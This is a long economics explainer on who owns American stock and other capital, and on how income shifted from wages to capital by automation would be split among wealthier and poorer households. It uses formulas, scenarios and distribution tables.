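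The foreign share on that last measure was only 16 percent in 1986. Rosenthal and Mucciolo think American tax law explains much of the growth. Foreigners generally owe no US tax when they sell American shares at a gain, and treaties often cut the 30 percent tax on their dividends to 15 percent or less. The federal government still collects corporate tax on the companies' profits before any owner is paid.

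Shaviro (2020), summarizing a Tax Policy Center paper, puts nonprofits' share of US stock at about 5 percent, including university endowments such as Harvard's. The Fed counts nonprofits with households, so its table has no separate line for them.

Governments own stock mainly through pension funds. State and local funds held $4.1 trillion of stock in June 2026, and as the teacher's pension showed, gains in these funds mostly benefit taxpayers. Federal pension funds held another $0.8 trillion, but most of that is probably in the Thrift Savings Plan, the federal version of a 401(k), and so belongs to individual workers. Governments also held about $0.7 trillion outside their pension funds. Rosenthal and Mucciolo found that government plans had about three quarters of the stock in defined benefit pensions, which suggests that private employers' plans have around $1.4 trillion.

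Foreigners own 29 percent of the $77.6 trillion of listed stock, defined benefit pensions 7 percent, nonprofits 5 percent, and governments 1 percent directly. That leaves roughly 58 percent for American families. This estimate is rough because pension funds own some foreign stock and the nonprofit figure is old.

The earlier example assumed that all $500 billion a year reached American households. If the money is instead added profit of listed American companies, families receive about $290 billion. The average stock-owning household outside the wealthiest tenth then gets around $830 a year instead of $1,400, and the average household in the wealthiest tenth gets $17,600 instead of $30,000.

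Americans also owned $14.4 trillion of stock in foreign companies in June 2026. If automation raised profits by the same percentage everywhere, Americans would gain about 65 cents from that stock for every dollar of added profit that left the country. Some of the capital that would earn returns from automation is abroad. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

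Foreign ownership hurts American households most when profits rise at workers' expense. If a household owned its full share of every American company, higher dividends could make up for lower pay, but foreigners collect part of those dividends. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, in a 2023 paper that Rosenthal and Mucciolo cite, found that rising company values had hurt the representative American household for roughly this reason.

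### How well each kind of capital fits

The next table sorts capital by how directly automation might raise its income. The values come from the Fed's accounts and are for June 2026, except the one for unincorporated businesses, which is for March. C corporations, which include nearly all large companies, pay corporate tax themselves.

| Kind of capital | Value | Link to automation | Main owners |
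|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | $77.6 trillion | Chipmakers, cloud companies and most of the largest employers | American families (58%), foreigners (29%) |
| Private C corporations | $3.6 trillion | Many AI and robotics startups | Founders, employees, venture funds, some listed companies |
| S corporations | $12.1 trillion | Mostly buyers of automation | Wealthy families |
| Unincorporated businesses | $16.6 trillion | Mostly buyers of automation | Families, including many landlords |
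| Land and energy | – | Sites, power and minerals for machines | Landowners, energy companies, governments |
| Homes | – | Very little | Most widely spread |

Family businesses are the hardest to classify as winners or losers from automation. A dental practice or a roofing firm can buy software that replaces its office staff, but so can its rivals, and competition then passes much of the saving to customers. Part of these owners' income is also pay for their own work, which a machine could replace. Few poorer families own such businesses in any case. According to 1Cademy's *Extreme Concentration of Stock and Business Equity Ownership*, a set of notes on an economics textbook, the richest quarter of households holds 97.7 percent of directly held shares and business equity.

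### Homes and land

Trammell and Patel argue that homes would gain little, which matters because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at $920 an acre. Raw land is therefore a small part of the price of a house. Most of the price pays for the building, which wears out, and often for being close to other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an economy that runs on machines.

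The part about buildings seems stronger than the part about location. If robots could build good houses cheaply, the price of existing houses would probably fall. But people also pay to live near relatives, schools and beaches. If machines made most other things cheap, families might spend more of their money on good locations, which nobody can manufacture. Trammell and Patel accept this for the most beautiful beaches, but not for ordinary houses around Kansas City.

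Morgan Stanley found that direct equity holdings accounted for half of the roughly $21 trillion rise in household wealth between early 2024 and early 2026, although they made up only about 30 percent of that wealth (Lichtenberg 2026, *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*). High mortgage rates also held back house prices in those years, so automation explains at most part of stock's disproportionate share of the gains.

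A family can live in its house whatever happens to profits. But a family with a mortgage needs wages to keep the house, and can lose it after a layoff.

Land that machines need is more likely to earn the returns from automation than land under houses. Trammell and Patel think land could eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories spread across the world. They also note that American firms are building data centers in the Gulf because of the oil there, not the workers. For now, owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, and that share shows few signs of rising. Most large energy companies are publicly traded, so an index fund already holds part of this capital.

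### Private companies and the rise from 8 to 19 percent

One reason to worry about private companies is that the gains from their early growth go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Trammell and Patel note that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very fast, largely by taking customers from older ones. Most of these firms are private while they expand.

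They expect firms to stay private longer as more of their value lies in technology instead of equipment. An unreleased AI model is harder for outsiders to value than a fleet of trucks, and a company that publishes the details helps its competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine the technology, so they will offer more for the shares than the public would.

Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent in 2025. Their footnote names two Federal Reserve series, the "closely held" (private) equity of nonfinancial corporations and the assets of nonfinancial corporations, and they apparently divided the first by the second. That ratio can rise without any change in how much business is private. If a car dealership has $10 million of assets, and buyers would have paid $3 million for it in 2000 but would pay $6 million now,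 its ratio rises from 30 to 60 percent even though the dealership hasn't changed.

Dividing private equity by all corporate equity avoids the problem. By this measure, the private share of nonfinancial corporations in the Fed's data was 17.9 percent at the end of 2023, 16.2 percent at the end of 2025 and 17.7 percent in June 2026. This is close to Trammell and Patel's 19 percent, but the share has not risen since 2023. These figures start too late to show whether it rose between 2000 and 2023.

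Most of this private equity also isn't in AI startups. S corporations make up 77 percent of all closely held equity. The law limits them to 100 shareholders and doesn't let venture capital funds own their shares, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't be S corporations. The startups belong with the private C corporations, which make up less than 4 percent of the value of American companies. That share may be too low, because the Fed has to estimate what private companies are worth. In October 2025 a share sale valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion, a sixth of the Fed's year-end total for all private C corporations.

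Small investors can't easily buy shares in private AI companies. Private share sales are mostly limited to "accredited" investors, who generally need an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. Some mutual funds hold these shares, but federal rules bar a mutual fund from putting more than 15 percent of its money into assets that are hard to sell.

### What owners of ordinary funds already have

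Companies tied to AI already make up a large part of any S&P 500 fund. Morgan Stanley's strategists expect AI-related stocks to account for nearly 40 percent of the index's earnings growth in 2026 and 2027, according to Lichtenberg.

Much of that earnings growth comes from one company in the index selling to another, so not all of it is income from automation. A chipmaker that sells $10 billion of chips to a cloud company might book $6 billion of profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads its $10 billion cost over five years. In the first year, their combined profit rises by $4 billion before any customer has paid for the machines' work. If customers never pay, the two companies lose a combined $4 billion over the five years, and a fund that owns both companies bears part of that loss.

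In its 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve found that the real value of publicly traded stock, including shares held through funds and retirement accounts, rose for every income group, in line with the market, Beren reports. Young families' private businesses lost value over the same years. Axios warns that a stock market crash would now cost households more, because stocks were a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom.

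Evidence over a longer period also counts against the idea that private owners always do better. *Rates of return on private and public businesses* (Bricker, Moore and Volz, 2025) calculates returns on private firms from the income and valuations that families reported in the same survey, after checking those reports against outside totals. Over the past 30 years, listed firms generally had higher returns than private ones, except in the years before the global financial crisis. This is strong evidence about the businesses American families own, such as dealerships and dental practices, but most of these are nothing like an AI developer, so it is weak evidence about the returns on the next OpenAI.

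Past technologies give another reason to doubt that AI developers will keep most of the gains. Trammell and Patel say in a footnote that the profits from a new technology have mostly gone to the owners of whatever is useful alongside it. Railroads enriched people who shipped goods more than they enriched railroad owners. If AI follows that pattern, a retailer or an insurer that uses AI well could gain more than the company that trained the model, and ordinary funds hold shares in many retailers and insurers. Trammell and Patel add that developers still tend to do better than the average firm.

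Listed companies also own parts of private ones, which gives people who own listed stocks a small indirect stake. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If OpenAI's value rose by $1 trillion, a 27 percent stake would gain $270 billion, or 0.35 percent of the value of all listed American companies. A family with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market would gain about $35. If OpenAI were fully listed and in the fund, the family would gain about $130.

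### When AI companies go public

Trammell and Patel's example of a company closed to ordinary savers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which nobody could buy directly in a 401(k). The example is already out of date because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public. By the end of June, SpaceX was the sixth-largest company in the United States, and its shares were 26 percent above the offering price, according to Strategic Group's *2026 Q2 Quarterly Investment Report* (2026). Anthropic filed to go public in October.

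Once a company lists, anyone with a brokerage account can buy it, but at a price that already includes its earlier growth. For example, a startup worth $10 billion while private might list at $1 trillion by selling 5 percent of its shares, and then double in value. Its value would have risen by $1,990 billion. The public's 5 percent would have gained $50 billion, about 2.5 percent of that rise, and the private owners would have received the entire gain before the listing. Insiders usually sell more shares in later years, but at the market price of the time.

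Index funds buy a company's stock only after it meets the index's rules, and most then buy in proportion to the shares available for trading rather than all its shares. So a saver whose only stock holding is an S&P 500 fund may own very little of a newly listed AI company for some time.

Listings still matter a lot if most of automation's profits lie ahead. A company that lists in 2026 and earns most of its money in the 2040s will pay most of it to whoever holds the shares then. But buyers at the listing will earn more than an ordinary return only if the listing price was too low.

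### The bottom half's share under different outcomes

The kind of capital that earns the returns makes a large proportional difference to the poorer half of households. They held 2.5 percent of all wealth at the end of 2024, about $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Half of American Households Hold 97.5% of the National Wealth* (2025), and 2.3 percent by mid-2026. In the table, American households receive an added $500 billion a year, all of it from one kind of capital at a time.

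| Capital that earns the added $500 billion | Bottom half's share | Average per household |
|---|---|---|
| All wealth equally | 2.3% | $170 |
| An index fund of listed companies | 1.2% | $90 |
| Private AI companies only | 0.1% (a guess) | $7 |
| Land for data centers, mines and power | 0.1% (a guess) | $7 |
| Land and buildings used as homes | 4% | $300 |

The index fund row uses the bottom half's share of stock, including stock held through workplace plans. If the $500 billion were the total profit of listed companies, including the part that goes to other owners, the $90 would fall to about $52.

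A sensible ceiling for the bottom half's share of private companies is 0.6 percent. That is its share of all stock outside workplace plans, listed and private together, and ownership of private companies is even more concentrated among the rich. At the ceiling, the average household in the bottom half would get $44 instead of $7. If listed companies earned 70 percent of the added income and private ones 30 percent, the bottom half would get 0.87 percent of it, or $64 a household, using the lower guess for private companies.

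The estimate for homes assumes that half of the bottom half's $4 trillion is real estate and divides that by roughly $50 trillion of household real estate nationwide. The true share could be about twice as large, since a family with a mortgage keeps the whole rise in the price of its house. Returns going to homes would help poorer households most, but Trammell and Patel think this outcome is the least likely. The gains would also be hard to use, because owners who stay in their homes receive no cash from the higher price and may pay more property tax. Families that rent would have to pay their landlords more.

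## How much income could move from wages to capital

Several earlier examples assumed that automation would add $500 billion a year to capital income. That is about 1.5 percent of the roughly $33 trillion in annual US income. Forecasts of the eventual shift run from almost nothing to nearly all income, mostly because economists disagree about how easily machines can replace workers.

### What decides capital's share

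Economists often describe production with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*a* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *a* sets the weight on capital. The exponent *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms respond when one input gets cheaper. In an example from Albrecht, wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms use 20 percent more equipment relative to labor, so the elasticity is about 2. Capital is a substitute for labor when the elasticity is above 1 and a complement when it is below 1.

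If competition makes firms pay for capital what the last unit of it adds to output, then

capital share = *a* × (*K*/*Y*)^*ρ*

Suppose capital's share of income starts at 30 percent and capital then doubles relative to output. If capital is measured in units that make *K*/*Y* equal to 1 at the start, *a* is 0.30. With an elasticity of 2, *ρ* is 0.5 and the share rises to 0.30 × √2, or about 42 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the share stays at 30 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the share falls to 15 percent.

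Capital's share of income is the return on each dollar of capital multiplied by the amount of capital per dollar of output. More capital lowers the return, so if capital doubles relative to output, the share grows only if the return falls by less than half. The table also shows the return and the wage. The calculations start with capital worth three years of output, which makes the starting return 10 percent a year before subtracting wear and tear.

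| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after *K*/*Y* doubles | Yearly return on capital | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.5% | +47% |
| 1 | 30% | 5.0% | +35% |
| 2 | 42% | 7.1% | +22% |
| 5 | 52% | 8.7% | +10% |

Wages rise in every row because workers have more equipment and the technology hasn't changed. Even where labor's share shrinks, output per worker grows proportionally more. But the split of the gains varies a lot. With an elasticity of 5, owners of capital get almost nine tenths of the added output.

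### Automation can also lower wages

The formula above holds technology fixed, but automation lets machines do tasks that only people could do before. In a model economy with many tasks, customers spend the same amount on each. There are four machines per worker, and a machine can replace one worker at any automated task. Pay is measured relative to what a worker could produce without machines.

When machines can do 30 percent of the tasks, pay is 1.95 times that level. At 40 percent it is 2.05 times, because people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do and there are plenty of machines for the others. At 60 percent pay drops to 1.8 times, and at 80 percent it is back to 1.0. By then there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people work at the same tasks as machines and earn what a machine earns.

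Pay falls in this example because automation has grown faster than the supply of machines. If firms had built 16 machines per worker by the time automation reached 80 percent, pay would be 3.0 instead of 1.0. Labor's share of income would be 20 percent in both cases, so a worker can't tell from the share alone whether pay will rise or fall. That depends on whether firms build machines as fast as engineers find new tasks for them.

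Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that a competitive economy has a labor share that maximizes wages, and that this share depends only on capital per worker. More automation raises wages as long as labor's actual share is above that level. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labor's share. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker, but wages rise only if AI complements labor, and they fall if AI is a perfect substitute for it.

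These results concern average pay, so a secretary whose job disappears may lose a lot in an economy where the average wage is rising.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments redistribute it. His argument depends on an elasticity above 1, because otherwise the rich drive down their own returns as they accumulate capital. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

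Past evidence strongly suggests that capital does not easily replace labor. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent, even though economies came to use far more capital. That would be an odd coincidence if machines had been replacing workers easily. A 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily substitute for labor. Research on individual firms and industries, including a 2021 paper by Oberfield and Raval, supports this finding. So do comparisons between countries, since advanced countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

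The direction of invention also suggests that labor is the scarce input. With a hundred workers and a thousand robots of equal ability, making the robots 1 percent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, yet inventors have mostly tried to save labor. Trammell and Patel add that if capital could expand production on its own, each advance in technology would raise the growth rate permanently, whereas growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

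Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarce relative to output and capital's share of income dipped. With an elasticity below 1, that share should have risen. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital could explain the dip. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found in 2014 that the conflict disappears after adjusting for depreciation and price changes and excluding housing.

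They expect the relationship to change under full automation, which they define as having plentiful capital and machines that can make every good and service or a close substitute. Today, a shortage of workers limits how much extra capital can produce. If robots can run the factories and build more robots, that shortage disappears, the elasticity rises above 1, and capital's share climbs toward 100 percent as owners keep investing.

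The historical estimates support only this argument's claims about the past. They are based on looms, trucks and office computers, which all needed workers, so they can't show what would happen with machines that don't. The argument's prediction follows almost directly from the definition of full automation, so the dispute is about whether an economy would ever meet that definition.

### Work that stays human

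People may keep paying other people for some services, such as nursing, teaching or live music. If machine-made goods become very cheap, spending could move toward this human work and raise its price, a pattern economists call the Baumol effect. Labor's share of income could then rise.

How much income moves from wages to capital depends on how readily customers replace human work with machine-made goods. Suppose they spend half their money on each, and machine-made goods then become ten times cheaper. If customers treat the two as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, human work's share of spending rises to 76 percent. If the elasticity is 2, customers switch to the cheaper goods and that share falls to 9 percent.

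Trammell and Patel accept that humans may always do some jobs, such as those of athletes and artists, but argue that full automation only requires each job to have a machine-made alternative close enough that customers don't shift their spending heavily to the human version. Many people would accept a machine for tax advice but perhaps not for a funeral. There is little direct evidence on how much of the economy is like tax advice and how much is like funerals, and people's preferences may change as they get used to machines.

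### Plentiful capital earns less

Albrecht objects that a rising capital share is very different from a share of 100 percent. Savers need a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year to put off spending, plus enough to cover what they lose as machines wear out or become obsolete. For capital to take nearly all income while workers still earn something, the return would have to stay above that level no matter how many machines there were.

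The earlier table shows why this is hard. With an elasticity of 2, doubling capital relative to output lowers the yearly return from 10 percent to 7.1 percent. If capital loses 5 percent of its value a year and savers want to earn 4 percent after that, they need a 9 percent return and will stop adding capital before it doubles. For capital's share of income to reach 95 percent, the return would have to fall to about 3.2 percent, less than the 5 percent lost to wear and tear. A higher elasticity makes this easier, and so do cheaper or more useful machines.

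AI equipment also loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. To cover depreciation and give savers a 4 percent return, a $100,000 machine that loses value at the older rate has to earn $9,000 to $14,000 a year, while a $100,000 rack of chips has to earn $34,000. Albrecht argues that rapid progress both makes machines better substitutes for workers and makes last year's machines obsolete.

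He sketches three paths. In the first, capital and labor continue to complement each other, and capital's share stays around 30 to 40 percent. In the second, capital easily substitutes for labor, but the return on capital eventually falls too low to justify more investment, so the share settles at perhaps 50, 60 or 70 percent. Capital grows without limit only in the third. He thinks Trammell and Patel skip the second path, where the economy might spend a long time even if it were heading for the third. That seems a fair criticism, though a capital share of 70 percent would already be a huge change for families that live on wages.

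### Competition and lower prices

Competition could pass much of the gain to customers, as it did with railroads. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI might become cheap and available everywhere, like the internet, with its gains widely shared, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also described a market that a few companies dominate, with more and more income going to the owners of capital that replaces labor. Barr did not predict which would happen.

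Competition removes excess profit but leaves the normal return that owners need to keep supplying machines. Suppose a firm replaces a worker paid $60,000 a year with a machine that costs $20,000 a year, including a normal return to its owner. If rivals can buy the same machine, prices fall until the $40,000 saving goes to customers. Labor has still lost $60,000, and the machine's owner still earns the normal return. Lower prices would help the displaced worker only a little, because the saving is spread across all customers.

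### Where the shares stand

Employees received 51.4 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2025, down from 58 percent in 1980, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of gross domestic income over the same period. Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Axios reports that a return to the 1980 share would give workers another $2 trillion a year, or $12,000 each.

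Employees' share has since fallen further, to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The full-year share may end up close to half, because it was 50.4 percent in the second quarter. The drop since 1980 is now worth around $2.8 trillion a year.

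Employees' share therefore dropped 1.8 points in a year, or about $600 billion, slightly more than the $500 billion in the earlier examples. Not all of that became profit, but profits grew fast, rising by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026 and by $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

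News reports often cite two other measures. The labor share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest in the series, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026), the economist Dean Baker calculates that after-tax profits reached 12.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter, up from 5.8 percent in 2000.

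### How much of the change is real

Only part of the income that employees don't receive goes to owners of capital. DiSalvo and York (2026), in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, divide each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees received 50.4 cents in wages and benefits, and nearly 17 cents went to after-tax profits, interest and rent. Another 6.7 cents went to proprietors and partners, whose income combines pay for their work with a return on their investment. Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software took nearly 17 cents. The government collected the remaining 10 cents or so in taxes on production, imports and corporate income.

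DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, prefer to leave out depreciation and those taxes. Employees then receive 68.3 percent of the remaining income, close to the 69 percent of the late 1940s but below the 75 percent of the 1970s. Capital's share is 22.6 percent, or 31.7 percent if all the income of proprietors and partners counts as capital income.

They also criticize the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method, which assumes that business owners pay themselves the average employee's hourly wage and treats the rest of their income as a return on capital. By their estimate, the share of owners' income that the Bureau assigns to capital has grown from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, one speaker goes further, citing research in which labor's share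 has not fallen at all when the accounting rules are held constant.

DiSalvo and York's figures undermine the claim that capital takes half of all income, but they also show a recent shift toward capital. Capital's share of net income was about 13 percent in the late 1940s, 17 percent in 2000 and 22.6 percent in 2026. Leaving out corporate tax also understates capital income, because that tax comes out of the owners' profits.

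In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation raises a different objection, that dividends and interest grew only 52 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent and after-tax profits 113 percent. Companies kept most of the extra profit. This is weak evidence that shareholders gained little, because retained profits belong to them and tend to raise the value of their shares. The national accounts also don't count share buybacks as dividends, so some of the "retained" money did reach shareholders in cash.

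### Technology or pricing power

Firms can also raise profits by charging more, which accounts for much of the jump in mid-2026. Morgan Stanley's economists found that nonfinancial companies' profits rose $400.9 billion in the second quarter, to 15.2 percent of the value those companies added, Lichtenberg reports. The companies raised prices by 2.30 cents per unit of output while their costs barely moved. If automation had driven the increase in profits, costs would more likely have fallen. Morgan Stanley doubted that margins could stay so high.

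Baker attributes the rise in profits to concentrated industries, weaker unions, longer and stronger patents and copyrights, and lower corporate taxes. His figures by industry fit an explanation broader than AI. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303 percent in computers and electronics, but also 590 percent in fossil fuels and 111 percent in retail, while GDP grew 53.5 percent before adjusting for inflation. Part of the increase he reports in after-tax profits reflects lower taxes, which move money from the government to shareholders without affecting wages.

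Technology still probably explains part of the longer decline in labor's share of income. Axios gives the example of a car factory where robots now do work that once took scores of people, so more of the price of a car goes to the factory's shareholders. Globalization and weaker unions also reduced labor's share over those decades, and their effects are hard to separate from technology's. If capital has complemented labor, building more machines would by itself have lowered capital's share, so the rise must have come from something else, such as automation of particular tasks or market power.

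The measured effect of AI is small so far. Economists at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, studied 321 occupations and found that real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the 11 where people use AI heavily than in those with little AI use. Employment did not change significantly. Lichtenberg reports that Apollo put the lost wages at about $28 billion a year and called this a minimum. That is less than 5 percent of the past year's $600 billion drop in employees' share. The estimate leaves out the profits of companies that sell chips and data centers, which have grown because of AI spending whether or not AI has replaced any workers yet. DiSalvo and York note that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before companies had released today's AI tools.

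### Three sizes of shift

To estimate who gains from automation, we need a starting division of income between labor and capital. We can get one from DiSalvo and York's figures by adding back corporate income tax, because the accounting rule counts capital income before tax, and by counting a third of proprietors' income as capital income. Total income is then about $25 trillion a year, with $18 trillion going to labor and $7 trillion, or 28 percent, to capital. The one-third split is a guess. If all proprietors' income counted as labor income, capital's share would be about 25 percent.

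| Scenario | Capital's share | Income moved each year, at today's total | Total income at which wages would not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 33% | $1.25 trillion | 7.5% higher |
| Large shift | 50% | $5.5 trillion | 44% higher |
| Near-full automation | 95% | $16.75 trillion | 14 times as high |

The last column matters because automation should also increase total income. In the small shift, labor's share falls from 72 to 67 percent, but if total income grows by 7.5 percent, labor still receives $18 trillion.

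A small shift would roughly repeat the change since 2000, with capital's share of net income rising five to six percentage points. It doesn't require machines to become good substitutes for workers in general, and the forces that have already raised profits could produce it with little help from AI.

The large shift is at the bottom of the range in Albrecht's second path. If investment alone caused the shift, with an elasticity of 2, capital would have to more than triple relative to output. The shift could happen with much less investment if AI took over many tasks that people do now. In the simple economy described earlier, capital receives 50 percent of income when machines do half the tasks.

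Near-full automation is close to what Trammell and Patel forecast. In the same simple economy, capital receives 95 percent of income only if machines can do at least 95 percent of the tasks and there are at least 19 machines per worker, so this would take a great deal of construction as well as better AI. Wages need not collapse, and Trammell and Patel say they might even be very high. But total income would have to grow about 14-fold just to keep wages where they are, which would take around 90 years at 3 percent annual growth, or 15 years at 20 percent.

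## Calculating who would gain and who would lose

If automation moved $1 trillion a year from wages to the profits of listed companies, and total income stayed the same, workers would lose about 5.6 percent of their labor income. That is a little less than the smallest of the three shifts in the previous section.

The first step is to divide the profits among stockholders. The Fed estimates that in mid-2026 the wealthiest tenth of households owned 88 percent of household stock, the next four tenths 11 percent and the bottom half 0.6 percent. With about 130 million US households, those in the wealthiest tenth would get an average of about $67,700 each, those in the next four tenths about $2,100 and those in the bottom half about $92.

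These amounts leave out other owners, taxes and the lost wages. The table brings them in one at a time.

| Yearly amount per household | Wealthiest tenth | Next four tenths | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household stock earns the whole $1 trillion, 130 million households | $67,700 | $2,100 | $92 |
| With 135 million households | $65,200 | $2,110 | $89 |
| American families own only 58% of the stock | $37,800 | $1,220 | $52 |
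| After 15% tax | $32,100 | $1,040 | $44 |
| Lost wages | −$22,200 | −$8,330 | −$3,700 |
| Net change | +$9,900 | −$7,290 | −$3,660 |
| Net change, counting stock in workplace plans | +$8,300 | −$6,950 | −$3,620 |

From the second row on, the calculation uses the unrounded share for the next four tenths, 11.4 percent. The 58 percent comes from the estimate of who owns listed American companies, and foreigners hold most of the rest. The tax rate comes from the accounting rule.

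Subtracting lost wages is the hardest step, because it requires the share of all pay that each wealth group earns. The standard official source, CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), ranks households by income rather than wealth. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, it puts average income before taxes and transfers at $26,200 for the lowest fifth and $412,600 for the highest. These averages include business and capital income as well as pay, but they suggest that the same percentage cut in pay would cost the top households many times more dollars.

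The table assumes that the wealthiest tenth earns 30 percent of labor income, the next four tenths 45 percent and the bottom half 25 percent. These shares are a guess. The wealthiest tenth includes many highly paid people but also many retirees, so its share of pay should be well above 10 percent but well below its share of stock. The table also assumes that each group loses wages in proportion to what it earns.

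The last row uses shares of stock ownership that include workplace plans (83.6, 15.2 and 1.2 percent). It is the better estimate because the 58 percent also includes stock in 401(k)s. Counting those accounts raises the bottom half's average result by about $44 a year.

American households as a whole end up $507 billion a year worse off, because foreigners, pension funds, nonprofits and governments receive $420 billion of the added profit and families pay $87 billion in tax on their share. Pension funds' gains and the added tax could come back to households later through lower taxes or more public spending.

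Take-home pay falls by less than wages do. A worker in the 12 percent bracket who loses $3,700 in wages also pays about $730 less in income and payroll taxes. The government loses that revenue, though, so someone eventually has to make it up.

### Inside the wealthiest tenth

The wealthiest tenth would gain $8,300 on average, but results would differ greatly between the top 1 percent and the other 9 percent. Households in the top 1 percent would receive about $167,000 each in added profit after tax. The next 9 percent would receive about $15,400 each, or $187 billion in total. This group would lose money overall if it bore more than 19 percent of the wage losses.

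That would happen if the next 9 percent earned a little over twice the average household's pay, which seems quite possible. A surgeon or a senior employee at a law firm with $1.5 million in index funds could therefore lose from the shift despite being in the wealthiest tenth. Only households in the top 1 percent are almost certain to gain.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the estimate that counts workplace plans and changes one input at a time. When the wealthiest tenth's share of the wage losses changes, the other two groups still split the rest 45 to 25.

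| What changes | Wealthiest tenth | Next four tenths | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$8,300 | −$6,950 | −$3,620 |
| 130 million households instead of 135 million | +$8,600 | −$7,210 | −$3,760 |
| No stock in workplace plans | +$9,900 | −$7,290 | −$3,660 |
| Tax of 28% instead of 15% | +$3,600 | −$7,160 | −$3,630 |
| American families own all the stock | +$30,400 | −$5,940 | −$3,550 |
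| Wealthiest tenth bears 20% of wage losses | +$15,700 | −$8,140 | −$4,150 |
| Wealthiest tenth bears 40% of wage losses | +$900 | −$5,760 | −$3,090 |
| Profits rise by $2 trillion while wages fall by $1 trillion | +$38,800 | −$5,560 | −$3,530 |

The average result for the bottom half depends almost entirely on lost wages. Doubling the profits improves it by only $88, while changing the wage split moves it by about $500 in either direction. Government payments can also change it easily, since $10 a month would be worth more than the added income from stock. Watson and Kraschel of the Tax Foundation attribute a slight fall in after-tax incomes for the bottom 80 percent between 2020–21 and 2022 to the end of pandemic-era policies.

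How much the wealthiest tenth would gain depends mostly on how much profits grow and what share goes to foreign and other owners. In Bayraktar's model, raising domestic households' share of automation profits from zero to 60 percent increased the yearly return on their wealth from 0.45 to 0.65 percent. Total household consumption rose by only about 1.5 percent, and poor households gained little because they owned so little capital.

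With the same inputs, the wealthiest tenth would break even if profits rose by 73 cents for every dollar that wages fell across the economy. The next four tenths would need profits to rise by $6, and the bottom half would need them to rise by about $42.

### The three scenarios

In the previous section, capital's share of income rises to 33 percent in a small shift, 50 percent in a large shift, and 95 percent under near-full automation. The next table applies the same ownership shares, tax rate and wage split to each scenario. It counts all the added capital income as profits of listed companies.

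In the first three rows, total income stays at today's $25 trillion. In the other three, total income grows just enough to keep total wages the same, and each group's share of wages doesn't change.

| Scenario | Added capital income | Wealthiest tenth | Next four tenths | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, no growth | $1.25 trillion | +$10,400 | −$8,700 | −$4,500 |
| Large shift, no growth | $5.5 trillion | +$45,700 | −$38,200 | −$19,900 |
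| Near-full automation, no growth | $16.75 trillion | +$139,000 | −$116,000 | −$60,600 |
| Small shift, income 7.5% higher | $1.87 trillion | +$57,000 | +$2,600 | +$160 |
| Large shift, income 44% higher | $11 trillion | +$336,000 | +$15,300 | +$960 |
| Near-full automation, income 14 times as high | $335 trillion | +$10.2 million | +$465,000 | +$29,400 |

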